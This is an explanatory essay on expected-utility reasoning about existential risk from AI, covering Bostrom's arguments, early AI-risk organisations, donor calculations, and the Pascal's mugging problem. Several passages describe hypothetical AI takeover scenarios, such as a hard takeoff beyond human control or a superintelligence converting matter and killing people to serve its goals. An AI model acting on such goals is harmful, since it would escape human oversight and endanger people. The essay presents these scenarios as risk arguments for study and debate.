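# Disagreements among AI-risk thinkers about expected utility and the priority of existential risk

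## What is the expected-utility argument for putting existential risk first?

Since about 2000, a small group of philosophers, economists and computer scientists has argued that artificial intelligence could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Many of them add that preventing this should come before other good works. Much of their case rests on expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. Because so many people might live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the risk to human survival can look more valuable than almost anything else a donor or a government could do.

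The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in two papers, published in 2003 and 2013. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about the numbers that go into the expected-utility calculation, and some doubt that anyone should act on such a calculation at all.

### Expected value and expected utility

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that buying such a ticket for 9,000 ducats would be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Expected utility accounts for this by replacing the ducats with a number for how good each outcome is.

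The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10.

- Take the umbrella: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 5) = 5
- Leave it at home: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8. The walker still ranks them in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. An expected-utility argument therefore has to establish how much better one outcome is than another, not just that it is better. This is hard when one of the outcomes is the whole future of the species.

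### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can endure, while a genocide is local but terminal for the people it destroys. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent world tyranny would also qualify. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

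Bostrom counted AI among the existential risks from the start. In a rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, he placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to do so.

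A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on such risks, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. A bad influenza pandemic could pass that threshold without much changing humanity's long-run future.

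The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. Provisions that Congress passed in December 2022 limit it to human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would count in American law as a global catastrophe at most. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys a range of definitions and asks, among other things, whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value. Extinction, the simplest case, is enough for the arithmetic in this section.

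### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies, which seems to favour haste. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that, with technology researchers had already sketched, each star's resources could support 10⁴² computing operations a second, while a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Across the supercluster, that is enough for about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, or about 10²⁹ for every second of delay. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he instead assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which still puts the loss above 10¹³ lives a second.

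These figures are speculative, and Bostrom said it mattered only that they were huge. He also set aside Ćirković's estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumed energy use far beyond what any known technology can achieve.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technological progress, even though delaying progress also loses lives. A delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could cause or prevent last for years or decades. In his best-known comparison, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If a good future would last a billion years, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth one percent of that time, or 10 million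 years.

The number of lives per second doesn't affect the comparison between safety and speed, because it multiplies both sides equally. Someone who thinks Bostrom's scenario of colonizing the supercluster is a fantasy can still accept that safety matters more than speed, as long as they expect the future to be long and roughly as good late as early. The number of lives does matter when reducing existential risk is compared with work on problems like malaria or poverty, which benefits people alive today.

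Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Every worthwhile life adds to the value of the world, and it adds as much in a billion years as it does now.
2. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the number of future lives is likely to be vastly greater than the number of people alive today.
3. An existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of that value, permanently.
4. People can now do things that lower the probability of such a catastrophe, at least slightly.
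5. One ought to choose the action with the highest expected utility.
6. Therefore anyone trying to do the most good, impartially considered, should put the reduction of existential risk first.

Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thought the reasoning also applied to many people who aren't utilitarians. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty instead of pleasure can reach the same conclusion, provided that a significant part of what they value keeps adding up as more people enjoy it. A modest discount on future goods need not change this either.

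Some people reject the premise about future lives. They hold that our duties are to people who exist or will exist anyway, and that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. On this "person-affecting" view, Bostrom wrote, extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. That made it a very important concern, broadly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, but no longer one that far outweighed all others. He added that if people now alive have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy the resources of the cosmos, they have an enormous personal stake in the outcome, but also a reason to want the technology soon, before they die of old age.

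The phrase "astronomical waste" originally referred to the value lost if humanity expands late. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, later writers typically use it for the value humanity would lose by never expanding at all.

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom restated the case with a far more cautious estimate. Even without counting space settlement or minds in computers, he argued, an existential catastrophe would lose more than the value of 10¹⁶ human lives. The Earth would reach that total if it supported a billion people at a time, each living for a century, for a billion years. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts that aims to show how such estimates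 have become inflated, with this passage.

### Maxipok

Bostrom summarised the practical conclusion in a rule of thumb he called maxipok, that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The premises above show that lowering existential risk has great expected value. To show that it deserves priority over everything else, one must also assume that nothing else we do now makes much difference to how good the long-run future is.

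*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, attacks that assumption, and it does so while accepting that the far future matters most. It splits the value of any action in two. Write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Let *x* be the action, and *b* a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. Then:

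gain from *x* = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the value gained by making survival likelier, and the second is the value gained or lost by making the surviving world better or worse. Maxipok includes only the first. Suppose that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century, and that a strong world government would remove the risk entirely but bring a lasting authoritarianism that makes the whole future 5% less valuable. If K_b is 1 and we ignore other dangers, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government lowers expected value by 0.04. Maxipok still favors the world government because it makes survival likelier.

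Bostrom had anticipated the general worry. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, with few in between. One reason to expect this division, he suggested, is that a good enough civilisation might gradually approach the best course open to it. If so, a 5% loss like the one in the example would tend to correct itself. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up the future's resources and use them differently, some well and others badly.

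This shows that the ranking can depend on how large the risk is. If the danger from bioweapons is 10% instead of 1%, the same world government comes out ahead by 0.05. I would not call this a refutation of the case for reducing risk, and neither does the article, which still treats that work as important.

### A billion-dollar example

If a $1 billion programme lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.99%, it saves 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 of the people now alive in expectation, at $1,250 per life. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected number saved to 10¹² and lowers the cost to a tenth of a cent per life.

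The programme looks good whether or not we count the future, but it looks unbeatable only if we do. The difference is clearest if the programme turns out to be a million times less effective than its backers hoped.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Counting 8 billion living people | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) | 800,000 lives at $1,250 each | 10¹² lives at $0.001 each |
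| One millionth of that (1 in 10 billion) | 0.8 of a life at $1.25 billion each | 1 million lives at $1,000 each |

A failure on that scale makes the programme a huge waste of money if we count only people alive today. But if we include future people, it still costs less per life saved than it did when everything went to plan and we counted only the living.

Four inputs produce these numbers, and the main disputes attach to one or another of them.

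Cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points is much harder if the risk is small to begin with, because that cut is a tenth of a 0.1% risk but only a thousandth of a 10% risk. AI-risk thinkers disagree about how likely catastrophe is. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes by 2100 at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came to regard catastrophe as close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI system could suddenly outrun the rest of the world. The computer scientist Paul Christiano takes the danger seriously but has long expected a more gradual transition than Yudkowsky does.

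**How far effort reduces the risk.** The example assumes that spending a billion dollars lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. In practice, nobody observes this number, and a badly chosen project could increase the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised this doubt about the Singularity Institute in 2012, before he became one of the field's most important funders.

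Counting 10¹⁶ future lives instead of the 8 billion people alive today multiplies the benefit by more than a million. This calculation also depends on the assumption that if humanity escapes this danger, it will survive all the later ones. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most sustained case that such assumptions exaggerate the value of reducing risk.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, separates the theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for ranking actions by the sum of their probability-weighted utilities. One can accept every estimate in the table and still reject the norm. Some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, partly to escape the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, in which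 a tiny chance of a vast payoff dominates the calculation. This proposal matters more for some rows of the table than for others. It is meant for chances like one in 10 billion, whereas insurers and safety engineers routinely deal with risks of one in 10,000.

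## What did the first organisations believe, and what did they want done?

Between 2000 and 2014, six organisations, most of them very small, began working on the danger from AI. They disagreed about how much to rely on the expected-utility argument, and one doubted that human survival was the right thing to maximise. The oldest was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose founders wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible and did not start from Bostrom's argument.

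### Yudkowsky's reversal

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute now called MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as they could because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, there would be no trade-off between safety and speed, and every year of delay would be a loss.

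By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer took it for granted that the AI would be good. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether such a mind would benefit the world and described a design meant to make it benevolent, or "Friendly". But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that at the time he still hadn't believed things could really go wrong, and compared his younger self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because death isn't quite real to him. He had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he assumed that if people lived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too smart to go bad.

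He changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done. He credited a new insight that a powerful optimiser steers the world towards whatever goal it has, and that its skill at steering doesn't make the goal a good one. MIRI says it shifted its focus to this problem, which researchers now call alignment, around 2003.

Yudkowsky also lost faith in the way he had been arguing. His careful arguments for going ahead at full speed had even included reasons to tolerate the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now thought those reasons worthless, because someone who doesn't know the rules can't estimate the penalty for breaking them. Only refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe could have saved him. That rule is far more cautious than maximising expected utility on one's best guesses, and it is hard to reconcile with the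 calculations that the institute later showed to donors.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected in the comments beneath Yudkowsky's essay. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first would probably not be the first to build it. Another reader answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome will be good.

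### The institute's case to donors

In 2009 Anna Salamon, a new member of the research staff, opened the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to a rough transcript of her talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she claimed that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one could save us. Wood (2009), in a blog summary also titled *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, noted that none of these claims depended on the details of any technology.

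Salamon's main argument for suddenness was that digital minds could be copied. The first would be hard to make, but the second would only require copying the software. If it could run on an ordinary computer, there could be billions of copies, and these could do AI research or earn money to pay for more of it. Programmers could also alter a digital mind and test the result in minutes, whereas raising a human takes twenty years.

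She thought an AI could kill people without hating them, because most goals would be better served by rearranging the matter in our bodies and surroundings. Since nobody could steer the intelligence explosion once it had begun, the designers would have to get the AI's goals right the first time.

Some of the institute's supporters worried more about delay. At the same summit, Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and a donor, went through a list of disaster scenarios and asked for a show of hands. A correspondent blogging the event for the magazine The New Atlantis estimated that 10% of the audience raised a hand for robots killing humans and 30% for the Singularity taking too long. Thiel said a delayed Singularity might be the most dangerous scenario.

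Salamon also gave the closing talk, in which she estimated what a donation could achieve. The New Atlantis (2009) recorded two of her inputs: about 7 billion lives and a 7% risk from AI, which its correspondent took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending. Multiplying them gives 490 million expected deaths. She estimated that every $100 of funding, or every half-day of work, would save about 800 lives, which works out to 12.5 cents a life. A reader later transcribed her estimate in the discussion under a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011).

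To save eight lives in expectation out of 7 billion, a dollar has to lower the risk by about one part in a billion. At that rate, $61 million would eliminate the 7% risk, so the estimate can apply only to the first few million dollars, before the easiest work is done. The billion-dollar programme described earlier cost $1,250 for each living person saved, ten thousand times as much. Salamon's figure depended on a very hopeful view of how much good a small amount of money could do, not on trillions of future people.

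Salamon warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, since it used many simplifications and rough figures. But she also said that the bargain seemed robust, and that even a gradual takeoff might only make it ten times worse. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, thought the estimate was much less robust than that. Salamon came to agree with him, saying that the issue looked more complicated than it had in 2009 and that her estimate was now lower, though still high.

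Shortly after the summit, a donor asked in an online discussion why he should give to the institute rather than to research on ageing. Salamon repeated the figure of eight lives per dollar, which she called very crude, and said that another $1,000 would pay for nearly a month's work by someone like the institute's summer fellows. That year's summer programme had brought in 15 people for varying parts of three months and cost about $30,000. The fellows helped to write academic papers, which were meant to make the subject respectable and attract talented or powerful people to work on it. A donation would therefore make AI safer only through several steps, any of which could fail.

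The institute was cheap to run. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and Salamon $36,000. They called part of their work "evangelism", which was meant to prepare for a team that would one day build Friendly AI.

The blog post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* made the same kind of estimate. It assumed a 10% risk from AI and supposed that 30% of researchers ignored safety but could be persuaded to care. It multiplied those figures, then divided by 100 and by the $100,000 yearly cost of a graduate student, and found that each dollar cut the risk by 3 × 10⁻⁹. The post equates this to a little over two lives per dollar, but with 7 billion people alive the correct figure is 21. Its author was suspicious of the result anyway, partly because the model lets one randomly chosen researcher decide the fate of humanity, when in reality groups do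 research. The tenfold error would not have changed anyone's donations, which suggests that people treated these numbers as rough.

One sceptic commented on the 2011 appeal that a back-of-the-envelope calculation that gives a result like eight lives saved per dollar is probably wrong. Karnofsky developed that objection much more fully. Another commenter doubted that the institute's work was sure to help. They argued that if powerful AI came from messy, trial-and-error engineering, studying only cleanly designed AI and discouraging everything else might make the messy kind more dangerous.

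### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute for a time, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. In October 2010 he published an essay attacking what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe, or coming close to a proof, will very likely end the human race. The essay also appeared on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

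Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that it was likely to. He complained that he had never seen the argument set out clearly, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into something with little respect for them.
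- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly improves itself beyond human control, is fairly likely.
- Unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design to begin with, a hard takeoff would very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds plausible, although he wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, an idea close to the assumption Yudkowsky had abandoned eight years before. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have always changed and exist in many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely the different outcomes of a hard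 takeoff were.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rest on our current understanding of physics, which might change, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a mathematically exact goal. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He said his own theoretical design, GOLEM, was closer to provable safety than anything the institute had made public, but that it needed far too much computation to build.

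He wanted researchers to build early systems instead, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Humanity would then know much more when deciding whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people. He also saw harm in waiting, because people were dying every day of diseases that AGI might help to cure.

The institute's sympathisers answered that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. They mainly feared that programmers would underestimate how complicated decent values are and so never manage to put them into an AI. They were less worried that an AI with decent values would drift. Others noticed that Goertzel had called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, and asked why he was confident that his own AI's explosion would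 turn out well. One of them argued that if he had solid grounds for that confidence, he was already working on Friendly AI, and the remaining disagreement was a technical one about how precisely a designer must understand an AI's goals to avoid disaster.

Goertzel had also listed Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea, and a reader asked for a reference. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) continued the argument more amicably in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. They began with beliefs they shared, including that humanity was on a risky course.

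Goertzel's plan needs a period in which AI is advanced enough to learn from but still too weak to do irreparable harm. Whether there will be one depends on how suddenly AI advances, which nobody in the exchange could settle. His doubts about solving safety through theory have held up fairly well, since MIRI now says that progress on alignment, including its own, has been small compared with what is needed. Goertzel took the difficulty as a reason to build and experiment, while MIRI takes it as a reason to stop.

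### The later organisations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and his argument for putting existential risk first shaped much of its work. In a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit (IEET, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, 2007), he again treated AI as one existential risk among others.

FHI had no common view on takeoff. Robin Hanson, listed as an FHI research associate on the title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), argued against a sudden takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom judged that a takeoff would probably be explosive. When FHI informally polled participants at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

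Seth Baum and Tony Barrett started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, in 2011. Baum accepted that the far future matters enormously but saw that many people aren't moved by it. In a 2015 paper he argued that most of the measures needed against catastrophes could be justified without appealing to the far future. Many disasters could happen soon, so preventing them helps people alive today, and many precautions are useful even if no disaster comes. He admitted that some measures make sense only for the sake of the far future. On AI, he and Barrett didn't offer one overall probability of catastrophe. They mapped the sequences of events that could lead to a superintelligence catastrophe so that analysts could see where to intervene.

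Karnofsky, too, preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that Open Philanthropy (2014) published, he said it was not very important to distinguish these very sharply from existential risks.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Price had met Tallinn in a taxi in Copenhagen, where Tallinn told him that in his gloomier moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Dechter (2013), who was struggling to build an AI algorithm at the time and was not at all worried, summarised Price's more modest claim from a *New York Times* article in *Is AI scary?*. Price argued that the possible danger made the subject important, whether or not a singularity was likely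 enough to deserve study for its own sake.

Price's argument is still a form of expected-value reasoning, but it requires much weaker premises than Bostrom's. A modest chance of disaster and some hope that study will help are enough to justify a few research posts at Cambridge, even if nobody has shown that the work is worth more than curing malaria.

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), founded in Switzerland in 2013, accepted that the stakes were astronomical but cared most about preventing suffering. Its researchers worried that a civilisation spreading through space might create suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth, for instance in vast numbers of sentient computer programs. In the formula given earlier, K is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. For someone who gives suffering enough weight, K could be negative, and making survival more likely would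 then make things worse.

FRI urged cooperation with people who hold other values and looked for measures that most of them would welcome. It didn't conclude that anyone should try to bring about extinction. One of its proposals was "fail-safe" AI, designed to at least avoid producing immense suffering if its makers lost control of it. Brian Tomasik, one of FRI's founding thinkers, expected a soft takeoff in which many parts of society adapted together, though he didn't rule out a sudden one.

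Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. It set out to win over mainstream AI researchers. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and began funding such work with $10 million from Elon Musk. Its Asilomar principles of 2017 said that efforts against catastrophic risks should be proportionate to the risks' expected impact. They also advised against strong assumptions about the limits of AI's capabilities, since there was no consensus on them.

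### Their positions compared

None of these bodies required its members to agree, so the table shows what their leading figures argued.

| Organisation | Expected-utility reasoning | Takeoff | Likelihood of AI catastrophe | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (2000) | Used it to appeal to donors; Salamon's figure counted only living people | May be sudden | 7% in Salamon's 2009 estimate | Make AI Friendly before making it powerful |
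| FHI (2005) | Bostrom's case for existential risk first | Bostrom expected it to be explosive, Hanson gradual | 5% chance of extinction by 2100, the median in its 2008 poll | Research on existential risks of all kinds |
| GCRI (2011) | Accepted it, but sought reasons that don't need the far future | No common position | Mapped routes to disaster without a headline figure | Practical measures against all global catastrophes |
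| CSER (2012) | A possible disaster justifies study | Left open | Left open | Serious academic attention to extreme technological risks |
| FRI (2013) | Accepted it, with most weight on suffering | Probably soft, according to Tomasik | More concerned with how bad the outcome would be | Prevent vast suffering |
| FLI (2014) | Effort in proportion to expected impact | Left open | Left open | Safety research by mainstream scientists |

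Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. By FHI's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy had for years stopped it from hiring and raising funds. FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, moved to London, and still works on preventing suffering. CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, while GCRI has kept its name and its broad interest in catastrophes. FLI moved from funding research to campaigning. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

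The Singularity Institute changed the most. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built a community of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and then worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 it turned to more engineering-heavy research, which its leaders said in 2020 had largely failed. Since 2023 its main aim has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in the 2024 strategy update, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run.

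MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had dropped plans for a formal fundraiser because it already had just over two years of reserves. Its estimate of the danger was by then far higher than Salamon's 7%. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both think humanity should enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Yudkowsky had called for research on such enhancement in December 2002, and offered his ideas to anyone willing to provide at least $100 million a year.

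## Does the argument rest on tiny probabilities?

The billion-dollar programme in the first section still looked worth funding when its effect was a million times smaller, because 10¹⁶ future lives made up the difference. This should worry a donor, because if a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small, then the donor should give money to anyone who can describe one. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Critics have used the name against work on AI risk so often that he has said he regrets inventing it.

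### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The number has four arrows, and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Even with three arrows, the result is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion 3s high.

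A stranger who claims that paying him five dollars will save *N* people is almost certainly lying, but an expected-utility maximiser still has to assign a probability to his claim. Let *p* be the probability that paying saves those people, and *c* the value of five dollars, measured in lives. Paying has the higher expected utility whenever *p* × *N* is greater than *c*. If utility rises in proportion to the number of lives, with no upper limit, then for any *p* above zero, a large enough *N* gives paying the higher expected utility.

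Under a common way of formalising Occam's razor, *p* falls as *N* rises, but too slowly to offset the growth in *N*. Each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis halves its prior probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about a million to one against. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, and adding another arrow makes the threat vastly worse while lengthening the program by only a few bits.

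Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay the stranger. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried about building an AI that followed the calculation. A person would dismiss the stranger, but remote possibilities of this kind could determine everything such an AI did.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to come back the next day with a multiple of whatever is in the wallet. Pascal replies that the bigger the promise, the less he believes it. So the mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he would keep any promise at all, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name his prize, 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, in exchange for a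 wallet worth one happy day:

(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky thought these numbers too small to create the real difficulty. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he said he would put the chance that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, which is enough to defeat Bostrom's mugger. The difficulty he meant starts with numbers like a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). It arises even without a mugger, because there are endlessly many hypotheses with ever larger payoffs. If the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum that defines expected utility never settles on a value, and the theory can't rank any actions.

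### Ways to refuse, and what they cost

The simplest defence is a ceiling on utility. If no future could be worth more to Pascal than 10¹⁵ happy days, then the mugger's offer has an expected value of at most a tenth of a happy day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. The drawback is that additional lives add little value as the total nears the ceiling. Someone whose ceiling is worth a trillion lives would consider saving a trillion trillion people barely better than saving a trillion.

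Putting a ceiling on the value of the future weakens the case for reducing existential risk less than one might expect. Even if the whole future can be worth no more than a trillion lives, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth 100 million lives. The billion-dollar programme would then cost $10 a life.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, without changing the utilities. He argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death, because they keep taking gambles they will almost certainly lose. He sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, while the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000.

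The gap between those two figures suggests how arbitrary any threshold is. A worse problem is that whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how one divides it up. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* (2022) notes that a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe per century is the same as a risk of roughly 1 in 5 billion per minute. With a threshold between the two, we should act on the risk if we measure it by the century and ignore it if we measure it by the minute. The same problem arises with everyday precautions. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and writer on existential risk, estimates in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who dismissed each crossing separately would never look, and the risk would add up over a lifetime.

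Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities themselves. Very few people can ever decide the fate of *N* others, so the prior probability that you are one of those few should be roughly 1/*N* or less. If the mugger threatens a thousand times as many people, his threat becomes a thousand times less credible, so the expected harm does not grow.

Yudkowsky used a story to show the problem with this penalty. The mugger tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of the universe. You still have to answer that he can't possibly save a googolplex people, because no human brain could take in enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. Later, a colleague discovers simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. You have to reject these too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex lives, and the people now on Earth would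 have more influence than the penalty allows.

Yudkowsky then worked out a milder version. If the sky is a billion times more likely to open when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, seeing it open raises the probability that he is honest from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*. With *N* lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, so you pay the five dollars while still almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this odd but had no better candidate. He suggested combining this one with the older penalty for complexity, and called the problem "wide open".

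The penalty doesn't rule out an enormous human future. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable galaxies could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the outcome depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking around the room is enough to show that you live on Earth at an early date.

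A cruder tactic is to be certain that the mugger is lying, or so confident of it that no offer could justify handing over the wallet. Crisford (2023), in *What is so wrong with the "dogmatic" solution to recklessness?*, defends this as the most promising way to justify refusing. He concedes that it won't prevent every gamble on a tiny probability, and that evidence could still raise the probability that the mugger is telling the truth.

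Others reply that the mugger might just as well kill people *because* you paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answers that nothing guarantees an exact balance, and when the stakes are this large, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to decide whether you should pay.

### The price of rejecting fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that refusing the mugger may be harder to justify than it seems. They use "fanaticism" for the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. This view follows from maximizing expected utility when utility has no upper bound. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), illustrates it with a choice between giving $2,000 to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, and giving it to speculative physics research that has a minute chance of letting blissful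 minds survive almost indefinitely in the far future. A fanatic gives to the research if the payoff is large enough, a conclusion most people recoil from.

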